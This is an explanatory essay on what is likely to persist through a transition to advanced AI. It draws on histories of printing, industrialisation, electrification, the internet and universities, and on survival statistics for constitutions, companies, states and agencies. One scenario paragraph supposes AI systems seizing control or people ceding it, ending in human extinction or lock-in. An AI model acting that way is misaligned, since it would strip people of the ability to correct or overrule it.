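# What is likely to stay the same through a transition to advanced AI

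## What does it mean for something to stay the same?

A transition to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would change much of how people work and govern themselves, but it would leave other things as they are. It matters in practice which things stay the same, because almost every plan for AI assumes that some will. People who propose a tax on AI companies assume there will be companies to pay it and tax offices to collect it. An engineer who designs an off switch assumes that somebody will control the power supply. People who save for old age trust that a court will enforce their claim on a pension fund thirty years from now. Economists, historians and AI researchers have all written about parts of this question, but they often use the same words for different things, so this section begins by defining its terms.

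### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers underestimated how large a change this is. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

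This definition specifies the size of the effect but leaves everything else open, including which parts of society change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four versions of it and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, for instance about what would count as a radical change in welfare or power. Another version, in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post about threats to humanity's survival, requires the changes to be irreversible. That version is poorly suited to asking what lasts because it assumes part of the answer.

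Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. It is defined by ability, whatever its effect on society, but definitions differ in how much ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires thinking at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) requires AI to equal most human experts, but only at intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, which excludes most actual jobs. By some older definitions, researchers reached AGI several years ago, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and by others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. When Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he named no definition or test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating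 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no generally accepted test exists.

An AI system can be AGI without being transformative, or the reverse. A system might match people at all cognitive work but change little for years because hospitals, firms and courts are slow to adopt it. Cheaper, narrower systems might transform an economy without passing anyone's test of generality.

In late 2026, AI systems are far ahead of nearly everyone at some cognitive work and behind a competent employee at other work. They are still weakest where success is hard to check. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models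 earned about 65% of the marks on tasks from the staff's own working week at the research group Epoch AI. Newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee when Hong repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

### Rules, and the bodies that act under them

An institution is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that structures how people deal with one another. Property and marriage are both institutions. An organisation is a body of people acting under such rules, such as a particular company, university or ministry. The distinction comes from the economic historian Douglass North. *Institutions* (North, 1991) describes institutions as "humanly devised constraints", including taboos and customs as well as constitutions and laws. A companion paper, *Institutional Change*, compares institutions to the rules of a sport and organisations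 to the players. Rules need enforcement, which North wrote can come from a person's own conscience, from retaliation by the other party, or from society and the state.

The same upheaval can affect the two very differently. North's example is the American Revolution, in which the colonists threw off the British government, a drastic change of organisation. But contracts from before the war stayed in force, and when Congress wrote the Northwest Ordinance of 1787 to govern the new western territories, it took much of the Ordinance's bill of rights from the old colonial charters. North concluded from cases like this that a legislature can change formal rules overnight, whereas customs and norms shift gradually. After a revolution, he argued, the mismatch between them tends to pull the new order some way back toward the old.

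Not everyone separates institutions from organisations as North did. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, treats organisations as a special kind of institution, since a firm has its own internal rules. Wallis (2008), in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, raises a more troubling objection. North treats institutions as neutral rules that stand above organisations, and Wallis doubts that this fits most of human history, in which powerful organisations made the rules and made different ones for different people. In his first example, American Democrats put the rules above their party by accepting the Supreme Court's ruling that George Bush had won the 2000 election. In his second, rival politicians in Kenya in 2008 changed the constitution to fit their organisations, creating the office of prime minister to end the violence after an election. How firmly rules bind the most powerful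 actors will matter a good deal if some of those actors are AI companies or AI systems.

Wallis also noticed that social scientists often describe a country's institutions as persistent even though its statutes, offices and ruling parties kept changing. They can do so only by naming the institution vaguely, as "the rule of law" or "secure property", which comes close to defining it by its results. He cites research on Brazilian bond markets, where the actual rules protecting creditors changed far too often to support any claim of a stable legal tradition. Anyone who claims that something lasted therefore has to specify what an observer would find unchanged.

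### Form, function and relative position

The statement that the British monarchy has lasted since 1600 might be a claim about form, meaning that the institution's name, legal identity or procedure continues. In that sense it is nearly true. Elizabeth I was on the English throne in 1600, and Charles III is on the British one now. The crown still passes by descent, an archbishop still crowns the new monarch in Westminster Abbey, and a bill still needs royal assent to become law. The one gap was from 1649, when Parliament abolished the monarchy, to 1660. The realm's territory has also changed, through union with Scotland and the loss of most of Ireland.

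Persistence of function means that the institution continues to do for people what it did before. Elizabeth I chose her ministers, directed foreign policy, summoned and dismissed Parliament when it suited her, and rejected bills she disliked. Charles III does these things, if at all, on the advice of ministers who answer to the House of Commons. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. Ministers now govern the country, and the crown's remaining role is mostly ceremonial.

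The statement could also be about a group's position relative to other groups in power, income or status. In 1600 the monarch was the most powerful person in the kingdom. Today a junior minister has more say over policy, and plenty of business owners are richer. Yet the royal family lives far better in absolute terms than it did then, since Elizabeth I had no antibiotics, anaesthetics or central heating. A group can lose its relative position while its living standards rise, which is one reason we can't tell from forecasts of general prosperity whether people will feel that their world has survived.

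An institution can also keep its function when its form changes. An American merchant who was owed money in 1775 could still collect it in 1790 through a court that acted for a different sovereign.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at the AI company Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) applied the puzzle of the ship of Theseus to human institutions. If sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left, is it still the same ship? Cowen thinks people will have to rebuild essentially every human institution around AI, and that they could argue endlessly over when the result became a new ship. The argument is easier to settle if we divide it into parts. Whether the ship has the same name and papers is a question about form, whether it still carries passengers to the same port is about function, and who has the good cabins is about relative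 position.

One of Cowen's own examples shows how some parts of an institution can stay the same while others change. He saw a think tank advertise for one employee who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. If that works, the think tank's name and its flow of reports to legislators could stay the same, while most of the people who used to write the reports would have to find something else to do. He expects much the same for a class he calls rule-followers, the able graduates of Oxford and Cambridge who go into London law, finance and consulting. Oxford might go on teaching and awarding degrees as before, but Cowen supposes that perhaps two-thirds of this class could lose their standing within 20 or 25 years, while still earning a comfortable living.

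These are one economist's guesses, and Cowen himself recommends being "broadly agnostic" about how the rebuilding will turn out. What people rebuild is sometimes worse than what they had. Cowen's example is Buffalo, New York, where he finds the pre-war buildings gorgeous and the post-war ones horrible. If every institution needs rebuilding, its function will survive only where somebody rebuilds it well, and the fact that an institution has kept its name is weak evidence that somebody has.

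### Period, probability and scenario

The forecast "it will last" is incomplete without a probability, a period and a range of scenarios. From here on, "invariant" means a feature that someone expects to remain, with all three stated.

The period matters because small risks add up. If an organisation has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Someone planning a five-year programme can therefore reasonably assume that a ministry with this level of risk will last, but someone designing a store for nuclear waste cannot. When forecasters state a probability, others can also check how accurate they are over many forecasts.

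Whether a feature stays the same may depend on which future scenario occurs. Three scenarios cover most of what people who write about advanced AI expect.

In slow diffusion, AI becomes very capable but the rest of society takes decades to put it to use. Cowen notes that the United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He expects AI to take less time than that, but much longer than the year or two he has heard from some people at Anthropic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds support for caution in AI companies' own measurements. Extrapolations from a well-known benchmark put the length of tasks that models can reliably complete at 33 times what OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times what Google measured on its own.

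In the scenario of fast change under human direction, AI transforms most work within a few years while people still decide what it is for. Even a single dictator with obedient AI systems would count as human direction. The best evidence for speed is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR put the recent pace of progress at Anthropic at roughly twice that of 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This does not contradict Naam, because research inside a laboratory can speed up while the models still struggle with the messier parts of a job, and while courts and hospitals carry on at their usual pace.

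In the remaining scenario, people lose the ability to overrule AI systems on the matters that decide how society runs, either because the systems seize control or because people gradually hand it over. Mowshowitz expects very fast progress would probably end this way and kill everyone, though he allows that it might go well. A milder version might leave people alive and comfortable under arrangements they could no longer change, an example of what researchers call lock-in.

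A single overall probability is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country's land registry has a 95% chance of still working in 2050 under slow diffusion, 80% under fast change with people in charge, and 10% if AI systems take power. If a forecaster gives these scenarios probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, the registry's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 77%. That figure is useful to a mortgage lender, but it would badly mislead anyone designing a safeguard against AI systems taking power, because the safeguard has to work in the scenario where the registry's chance is only 10%.

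### Five kinds of candidate

Candidates for invariants differ most in what it would take to end them.

| Kind | Examples | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of nature and logic | The speed of light, conservation of energy, problems that no computer program can solve | Nothing that people or AI systems can do |
| Built structures | Power grids, ports, housing | Decay, destruction, replacement |
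| Legal rules | Property, contract, constitutions | Repeal, or a failure to enforce them |
| Organisations | Companies, universities, ministries | Bankruptcy, merger, abolition |
| Human traits | The need for sleep, attachment to one's children, concern for status | Changes to human bodies or upbringing, or extinction |

Limits of nature and logic hold in all three scenarios, but people can be wrong about where those limits lie. A few years ago, many mathematicians would have called the Riemann hypothesis out of reach. They would have been guessing about how hard it was to prove, and they would have been wrong. If the hypothesis had been false, no amount of intelligence could have proved it. Customs and other informal rules are harder to classify. People make them, as they make statutes, but a parliament can't simply repeal them. They behave more like human traits, so they belong in that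 row, along with habits.

Most things that planners hope to rely on combine several different elements. A power grid obeys the laws of electricity, consists of wires and transformers, operates under licences and tariffs, belongs to a utility company and exists because people want light and heat. The company could go bankrupt without interrupting the power supply.

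## What did earlier technological shifts leave in place?

In each large technological shift of the past, people kept some institutions, altered others and gave up the rest. Farming, printing, industrialisation, electrification and the internet cover a fair range of these shifts. Their speed varied enormously. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, while half of American adults were online about ten years after the first web page.

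### Farming

People in the Middle East began planting crops and keeping herds around 9000 BCE. The first states formed there only shortly before 3000 BCE, and the oldest known law code, that of King Ur-Nammu of Ur, dates from about 2100 BCE. So we can't learn from the shift to farming how courts, parliaments or tax offices cope with a change of that size, because none existed yet.

People kept older, more general practices when they took up farming. Foragers buried their dead, played music, traded obsidian over hundreds of kilometres and kept dogs, and farmers went on doing all of it. Marriage and kinship probably continued too. Anthropologists have found both among nearly all the foragers and farmers they have studied, though we can't tell from skeletons what the rules were at the time. Property changed more. A foraging band might own tools and defend a territory, but a farmer needs a claim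 to a particular field from sowing to harvest, and usually wants to leave it to someone. Foraging once fed everyone on earth, but it is now the main livelihood of only a few small groups.

A claim that an institution survived should specify for whom, even for the few on this short list. Ancient DNA shows that farming came to Britain around 4000 BCE with migrants from the European mainland, who almost entirely replaced the foragers already there. Kinship and burial lasted in Britain, but the foragers left hardly any descendants to practise them.

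### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the 1450s, and the Catholic Church was soon ordering printed indulgences, certificates that reduced the punishment for sins. Two generations later, Martin Luther's followers used the press to attack the Church, which lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation. In 1559 the pope issued an Index of forbidden books, and his successors kept one in force until 1966. The Church kept its papacy, sacraments and law, but it never recovered its monopoly on religious teaching in western Europe.

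Printing reduced commercial book copying to almost nothing within a few decades. Even the German abbot Johannes Trithemius, who wrote a defence of scribes in 1492 arguing that parchment would outlast printed paper, had it printed. But the scribes' skill stayed in use for about another four hundred years, because printers could not economically produce a single contract or letter. Some scribes found work writing these documents, and clerks went on writing them by hand until the typewriter.

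Universities survived the spread of printing, even though much of a medieval lecture consisted of reading out a book that students could not afford. *Review of William Whyte*, by the former British universities minister Willetts (2026), relates from Whyte's new history that Luther worried printing would spread untruth, and that others feared cheap print or coffee houses would supplant the universities. Europeans created, restored or remodelled 80 universities between 1500 and 1600. Whyte's explanation is that courtiers, who needed learning, were replacing knights in the service of kings, which has little to do with printing.

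### Industrialisation in Britain

Britain had a Parliament, a common law built up from judges' decisions, and a titled landowning class both before and after its industrial revolution. But Parliament came to answer to different people. Before the Reform Act of 1832, the growing cotton town of Manchester elected no members of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, elected two. The titled landowners kept their titles and many of their estates, but they lost relative position as cheap American grain cut their rents from the 1870s and the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the House of Lords' veto over most bills.

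Guilds are associations of people who have something in common and pursue shared purposes, and the great majority formed around an occupation (Ogilvie 2014, *The Economics of Guilds*). English guilds once decided who could practise a trade in their town. Many had stopped enforcing such rules well before the first cotton mills, and Parliament removed most of the remaining legal support when it repealed compulsory apprenticeship in 1814 and ended exclusive trading rights in the boroughs in 1835. More than a hundred of their successors, the livery companies, still exist in the City of London. They have kept the form of guilds but generally lost the original function, and now run schools and charities and hold dinners. The Goldsmiths' Company is an exception, since it still tests and marks precious metal as it did in the Middle Ages.

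Parliament also added institutions that industry had made useful. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the ban. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 let investors limit their losses to the money they had put into a company, so strangers could pool savings to build something like a railway without risking their homes.

None of this continuity helped the hand-loom weavers. Britain's cotton trade had roughly 240,000 of them around 1830 and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. The common law under which they sold their cloth remained in place, but demand for it had collapsed.

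### Electrification

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that such delays are normal. American manufacturers had taken about forty years to get the full benefit of the dynamo, an electric generator.

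Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines the next year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. The share was 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

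The main obstacle was the existing factory. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the next arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered.

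The large gain came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings that did not have to support drive shafts. Devine quotes an engineer who found in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same machines and workers. But an owner needed a new building to get the full benefit, and few would scrap a serviceable old one. Electricity from utilities also stayed fairly expensive until the middle of the First World War.

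When manufacturers finally rebuilt in the 1920s, output grew by more than 5% a year relative to the capital and labour they used, after about three decades at less than 1%. David and Wright attribute only part of this growth to electricity. Mass immigration had also ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

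Factories, their owners and the wage contract survived electrification, but factory layouts and working methods changed. Shafts and belts disappeared slowly, and one shoe factory in Maine used them until 1962.

### The internet

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". He was angry about a new American law against indecent material on the internet. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments. He argued that the law of property and identity rests on physical things, that nothing online is physical, and that governments therefore had no means of enforcement that people online needed to fear.

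Ten years later the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu answered him in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). One of their main cases began in 2000, when a Paris court ordered Yahoo, then a leading American web company, to keep French users away from the Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo objected that it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that network addresses would identify about 70% of the French ones. Yahoo's French subsidiary had assets the court could seize, and in early 2001 Yahoo banned the items from its auctions. Goldsmith and Wu concluded that a government can enforce its laws online without reaching every user. It can pressure the companies within its borders that connect people, run searches or process payments, and it only needs to make a forbidden activity troublesome enough that most people give it up.

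They were right about the states. In 1997, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions of the law that had angered Barlow, so he got the result he wanted from a body whose authority online he had denied. Barlow was closer to the truth about how hard enforcement would be. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, but people kept copying songs elsewhere, and American record companies' yearly revenue fell by about half over the next 15 years. Copyright law survived, but album sales shrank to a fraction of their former size. Local newspapers lost most of the classified advertising that had paid for their reporters, and video rental shops nearly disappeared.

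### Universities and monasteries

Universities have existed through four of these five shifts, so they are the best single institution to follow. In *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium*, the Harvard economists Cutler and Glaeser (2026) begin their explanation with universities' origins as medieval guilds of teachers. Universities still give their faculty unusual freedom, which attracts people who care about knowledge for its own sake. These people and philanthropists have kept finding new things for universities to do, so universities have changed in ways that firms rarely do. Cutler and Glaeser think the same freedom explains why professors so often quarrel with the authorities, their employers and one another.

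The guild origin fits Paris better than Bologna, where foreign law students formed the association for protection against the townspeople and hired the professors. In both cities the university was at first only a group of people, with no buildings of its own. A passage in the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Glory and the Vision* (2015) identifies the association of masters and scholars as the real inheritance from the Middle Ages, since most of the ceremony has also gone.

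What universities produce has changed several times. Medieval students came to study law, theology or medicine. For centuries after the printing press arrived, universities mainly trained clergy and taught young aristocrats, while most scientific researchers worked elsewhere, according to the Good Science Project's *Unbundling the University, Part 3*. Research became a central duty of professors only in the nineteenth century, on a model associated with the University of Berlin, founded in 1810. Mass education came later. The world had about 13 million students in 1960 and has more than 260 million now, according to Mulgan's *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world* (2026).

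How much of this faculty freedom caused is disputed. The legal scholar Madison, in *News*, calls Cutler and Glaeser's view "US-centric" and questions how far it generalises. The view is open to question even in the United States, because final authority at nearly every American university lies with a board of outside trustees, as the law professors Daniel Hemel and David Pozen point out in a paper Madison cites. Sgourev (2026), in *The Downstairs Gentry*, goes further and argues that faculty have lost their power and kept only their loyalty. These last two objections are mostly about who runs the university. A professor with no say over the budget may still choose what to study, which could be enough for the kind of invention Cutler and Glaeser describe.

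The timing is harder for them to explain. Many universities, above all in southern Europe, seem to have fallen into what the economists de la Croix and Morault call "an intellectual coma" after the Scientific Revolution. They suspect that religious division had stopped scholars and ideas from moving about. In France, revolutionaries abolished the universities. Germany had 35 in 1789 and lost 18 of them in the upheavals that followed, and the Prussian state then founded the University of Berlin. In that instance, at least, the reinvention owed as much to war and a government as to the professors. Monopoly is another, less flattering explanation for universities' survival. In *universities would prefer not to*, Robbins describes higher education as a monopoly because nobody else grants college degrees.

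In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, the political scientist Munger (2026) takes up Cutler and Glaeser's idea and argues that the university will survive AI. His first reason is that any AI-powered rival must win users away from an institution whose graduates hold high positions almost everywhere. He adds that universities can work on a long timescale because tenure lets a researcher spend decades on one dataset or risk years on an experiment that finds nothing. Few companies would pay for either. Munger's most original point is that universities are hard to destroy because they are decentralized. The Aztec Empire concentrated its power and fell when the Spanish removed its rulers, whereas Oxford, which is older, is a loose network of colleges and customs with "no single node to remove".

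Munger's forecast that universities will last depends on academics changing them again, this time by using AI throughout their research while keeping their independence. Universities have changed greatly before, and today's Oxford has very little in common with the medieval one. He fears that many academics will try to ban AI instead, like a dockworkers' union that keeps out better machinery to protect its members' way of life. Even then, he doesn't expect universities to disappear overnight. He gives no probability, and his period is only "the time horizon I can imagine understanding", so his forecast is still some way from an invariant in the sense defined earlier. But it has a better record so far than the opposite forecast, which the management writer Peter Drucker made in 1997. He predicted that big campuses would be relics within thirty years, and one year of that period remains.

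Mulgan is less confident about universities, because of what happened to the monasteries. Five hundred years ago, monasteries were also rich centres of learning that looked permanent. Henry VIII closed those in England within a few years, and Mulgan argues that those elsewhere in Europe declined because they failed to grasp what printing and the new learning meant. He sees the same inertia in universities, which apply experiment and evidence to other subjects but not to themselves.

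His comparison is weaker on printing than on politics. Italy's first printers set up their press in a Benedictine monastery at Subiaco in the 1460s. Many abbeys in Catholic Europe were still wealthy enough to rebuild on a grand scale in the eighteenth century. Most of the great closures there came between the 1780s and the 1830s, when governments wanted their land and money. Some monasteries, such as Melk in Austria, have never closed.

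The English case counts against Munger's point about structure. England's monasteries had no single node to remove either. Some 800 religious houses operated under many different orders and abbots, and the Crown closed every one between 1536 and 1540. Having many separate parts protects an institution when one part fails, but it gives little protection against a government that can pass a law against all of them at once.

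### A pattern, and the missing failures

In all five shifts, the losses fell most heavily on work that depended on a single technique, such as copying books or weaving by hand. General rules such as contract law lasted better, since a court can enforce a debt for printed books as easily as one for manuscripts. Many organisations, including the livery companies and the universities, kept their names but changed their purposes. Governments mostly added to the old rules instead of replacing them. When a large institution did end outright, the immediate cause was usually a political decision, even where a new technology had helped to change who held power and what they wanted. In every case, people still did the work and made the rules, which may not be true with advanced AI.

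The past probably looks more stable than it was, because institutions that still exist are easier to think of. In *The monk tax*, Haldar repeats a popular statistic: of 66 institutions that have existed without a break since the sixteenth century, 62 are universities. That may be true, but it doesn't show how likely a university was to survive, because it leaves out the ones that closed. The University of Oxford's *I.1. University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* covers some of those closures. Of the around 50 universities founded by 1400, only 32 were still active that year, so more than a third had failed decades before Gutenberg's printing press.

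The choice of country can mislead in the same way. Britain is the usual example of industrialisation, and it kept its Parliament and its crown. But France had three republics, two empires and several kings between 1789 and 1900. Japan's new government abolished the feudal domains in 1871 as it set out to industrialise, and Russia's monarchy fell in 1917 after a few decades of rapid factory growth. A historian who followed each of the governments of 1780 forward would find far less continuity than one who looked only at Britain's.

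Institutions that survive can also be the reason others closed or were never founded. Scholars started a university at Northampton in the thirteenth century, but Henry III closed it in 1265, partly to protect Oxford. Willetts recounts that Oxford and Cambridge then kept new universities out of England for centuries. Northampton did not get another university until 2005.

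## How long do constitutions, states, companies and agencies last?

Researchers need a list of every member of a group, with start and end dates, to count the failures as well as the survivors. They have compiled such lists for constitutions, companies, empires, government agencies and international organisations. Most of these researchers use survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study human deaths and machine failures. They report typical lifespans from about ten years for a company on the stock market to two or three centuries for an empire, but these figures depend heavily on what each researcher counts as an ending.

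### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance that something still in existence ends in the next unit of time. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies, nobody founds any more, and 5% of those still in business close each year, whatever their age. About 50 close in the first year, and fewer close in each later year because fewer remain. If N(t) companies remain after t years, their number changes at the rate dN/dt = −λN. The solution is N(t) = N(0) exp(−λt). Dividing by the starting number gives the share that survives:

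S(t) = exp(−λt)

The half-life is the time by which half the companies have closed. Setting exp(−λt) equal to 1/2 gives t = (ln 2)/λ ≈ 0.693/λ, which is about 14 years in this example. The mean lifespan is 1/λ, or 20 years. It is longer than the half-life because a few companies last a very long time.

Under a constant hazard, a company that has lasted 80 years has the same chance of lasting ten more as one that opened yesterday. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). When the hazard changes with age, the total accumulated hazard replaces λt in the formula, giving S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du). If the hazard falls with age, an older company is more likely than a newer one to last another ten years.

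### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to trace every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, and found 792. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. Western European constitutions lasted 32 years on average and African ones about ten. When Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported that only 14 of about 900 constitutions had ever reached 100, though many of the others had been adopted less than 100 years earlier.

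A constitution's risk of ending seems to fall slowly with age. The survival figures imply an average risk of about 3.9% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% a year from then until 50. A passage from the book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), says the risk peaks at 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to 2.0% by age 50. Those rates look too low, because if the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, more than 60% of constitutions would still be in force at 18, while the survival figures imply about half.

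In this dataset, a constitution ends when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. An amended constitution counts as the same one. This is usually reasonable, because amended texts closely resemble the old ones (a correlation of 0.98 across 92 features) and replacements resemble them much less (0.53). But South Korean governments have overhauled their whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan's government made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

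The definition also affects one of the study's main findings. The study estimates that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if it is easy to amend, against 13% if it is hard to amend. Easy amendment may well relieve pressure that would otherwise destroy the document. But it also lets politicians create what is in effect a different constitution without the old one being counted as replaced, so some of the gap is probably due to the definition. Amendments are far more common than replacements. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, the latest update to the data, runs to 2025 and adds 74 amendments but only four new constitutions.

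### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. In every business sector, a company's risk of dying was roughly the same at any age, and the half-life was about ten years. Newly listed companies did slightly better for their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors.

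The estimated half-life of companies depends on how the researcher treats those still alive when the data end. Using only companies that both appeared and disappeared within the period, Daepp and colleagues got a half-life of seven years. That figure is too low because it leaves out the longest-lived companies. The usual remedy is to count each survivor's years so far without counting a death. Dividing the total number of deaths by the total years lived by all companies gave a hazard of 5.8% a year and a half-life of nearly 12 years. Two other methods that include the survivors gave half-lives between 10 and 11 years.

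In this study, a company dies when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A company's birth is its first year of reported sales in the database, which may come decades after its founding. The ten-year half-life therefore measures how long a company stays independent and on the stock market, and is a much weaker guide to how long anyone keeps making its products.

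Extending the result far beyond the 60 years of data is also risky. With a hazard of 10% a year, Daepp and colleagues calculated that about 1 company in 22,000 would reach age 100, and that none out of 100 million would reach 200. With their own lower estimate of 5.8%, about 1 in 330 would reach 100. Yet several companies, especially in Japan and Europe, have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and stayed independent until 2006, when a larger firm bought its assets. Some companies evidently have a much lower hazard than the typical listed company.

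### Empires and states

Samuel Arbesman's "The Life-Spans of Empires" (2011) found that the lifespans of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fitted a constant hazard, with a mean of about 220 years. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) found the same pattern in 168 empires from the last five thousand years, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. His statistical test found no sign of a departure from a constant hazard, but he had fitted the curve to the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

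A team led by Marten Scheffer reached a different answer in 2023, using one database of 324 premodern states and another of 291. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The team suggested that inequality, environmental damage or growing complexity might gradually weaken a state.

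But young states might only look safer because those that failed early are missing from the records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left few traces or been classed as an uprising. One of the two databases mostly sampled history at hundred-year intervals, so it could easily miss a short-lived state. Wand built a model in which every state has the same constant risk of collapse, but is more likely to be recorded the longer it lasts. It fitted the larger database about as well as the ageing model did, and the smaller one slightly less well. He does not claim to have refuted Scheffer's team, and we can't yet tell from the data whether a state's risk of collapse rises with age.

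The datasets also mix very different kinds of ending. The larger one, which Kemp built and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), counts anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of ruling dynasty. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an end. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but lists each Chinese dynasty separately. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, they kept the examinations for officials and much of the legal code, so much of what the state did continued after the datasets record its end.

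### Government agencies and international organisations

Government agencies have a reputation for lasting for ever, partly because of the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed within American federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973. If they disappeared at a constant rate, it was about 0.3% a year, which gives a half-life of roughly 200 years.

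David Lewis challenged this in "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002). He followed the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by 1997. If Congress and presidents created them at an even pace and each agency's yearly risk of ending was constant, the half-life was around 15 years. Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents gained power.

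Both can be right, because they studied different agencies. Kaufman began with the agencies that existed in 1923, by which time many weaker ones had already gone, and he looked only inside the permanent departments. Lewis followed new agencies from their creation, including many outside the departments. The results also depend on how reorganisations are counted. When a president merges two bureaus and renames the result, a researcher can record two closures and a creation, one closure, or none. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving as long as it remained a distinct unit, even under a new name or in another department. Lewis's figure is the better guide to how long an agency just set up to regulate something new will last, and Kaufman's is better for a long-established bureau.

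International organisations also die out more often than their reputation suggests. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's "Death of International Organizations" (2020) covers more than 500 bodies that governments set up between 1815 and 2015, and over a third have ceased to exist. Some of the survivors may no longer do their job. In "Life, Death, or Zombie?" (2018), Julia Gray found that about 52% of the international economic organisations she examined were active, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still existed but made little or no progress toward their goals.

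### Predicting from age alone

Often there is no dataset for the thing in question. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose somebody comes across a thing at a random moment of its life. The fraction of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it is T years old and has F years left, that fraction is T/(T + F). F is greater than some number t exactly when the fraction is below T/(T + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of T/(T + t) of being below that value. So

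P(it lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Under Gott's rule, a 900-year-old university would have a 90% chance (900/1,000) of lasting another century, and a 19-year-old constitution would have a 16% chance (19/119). Gott first tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. Under the rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

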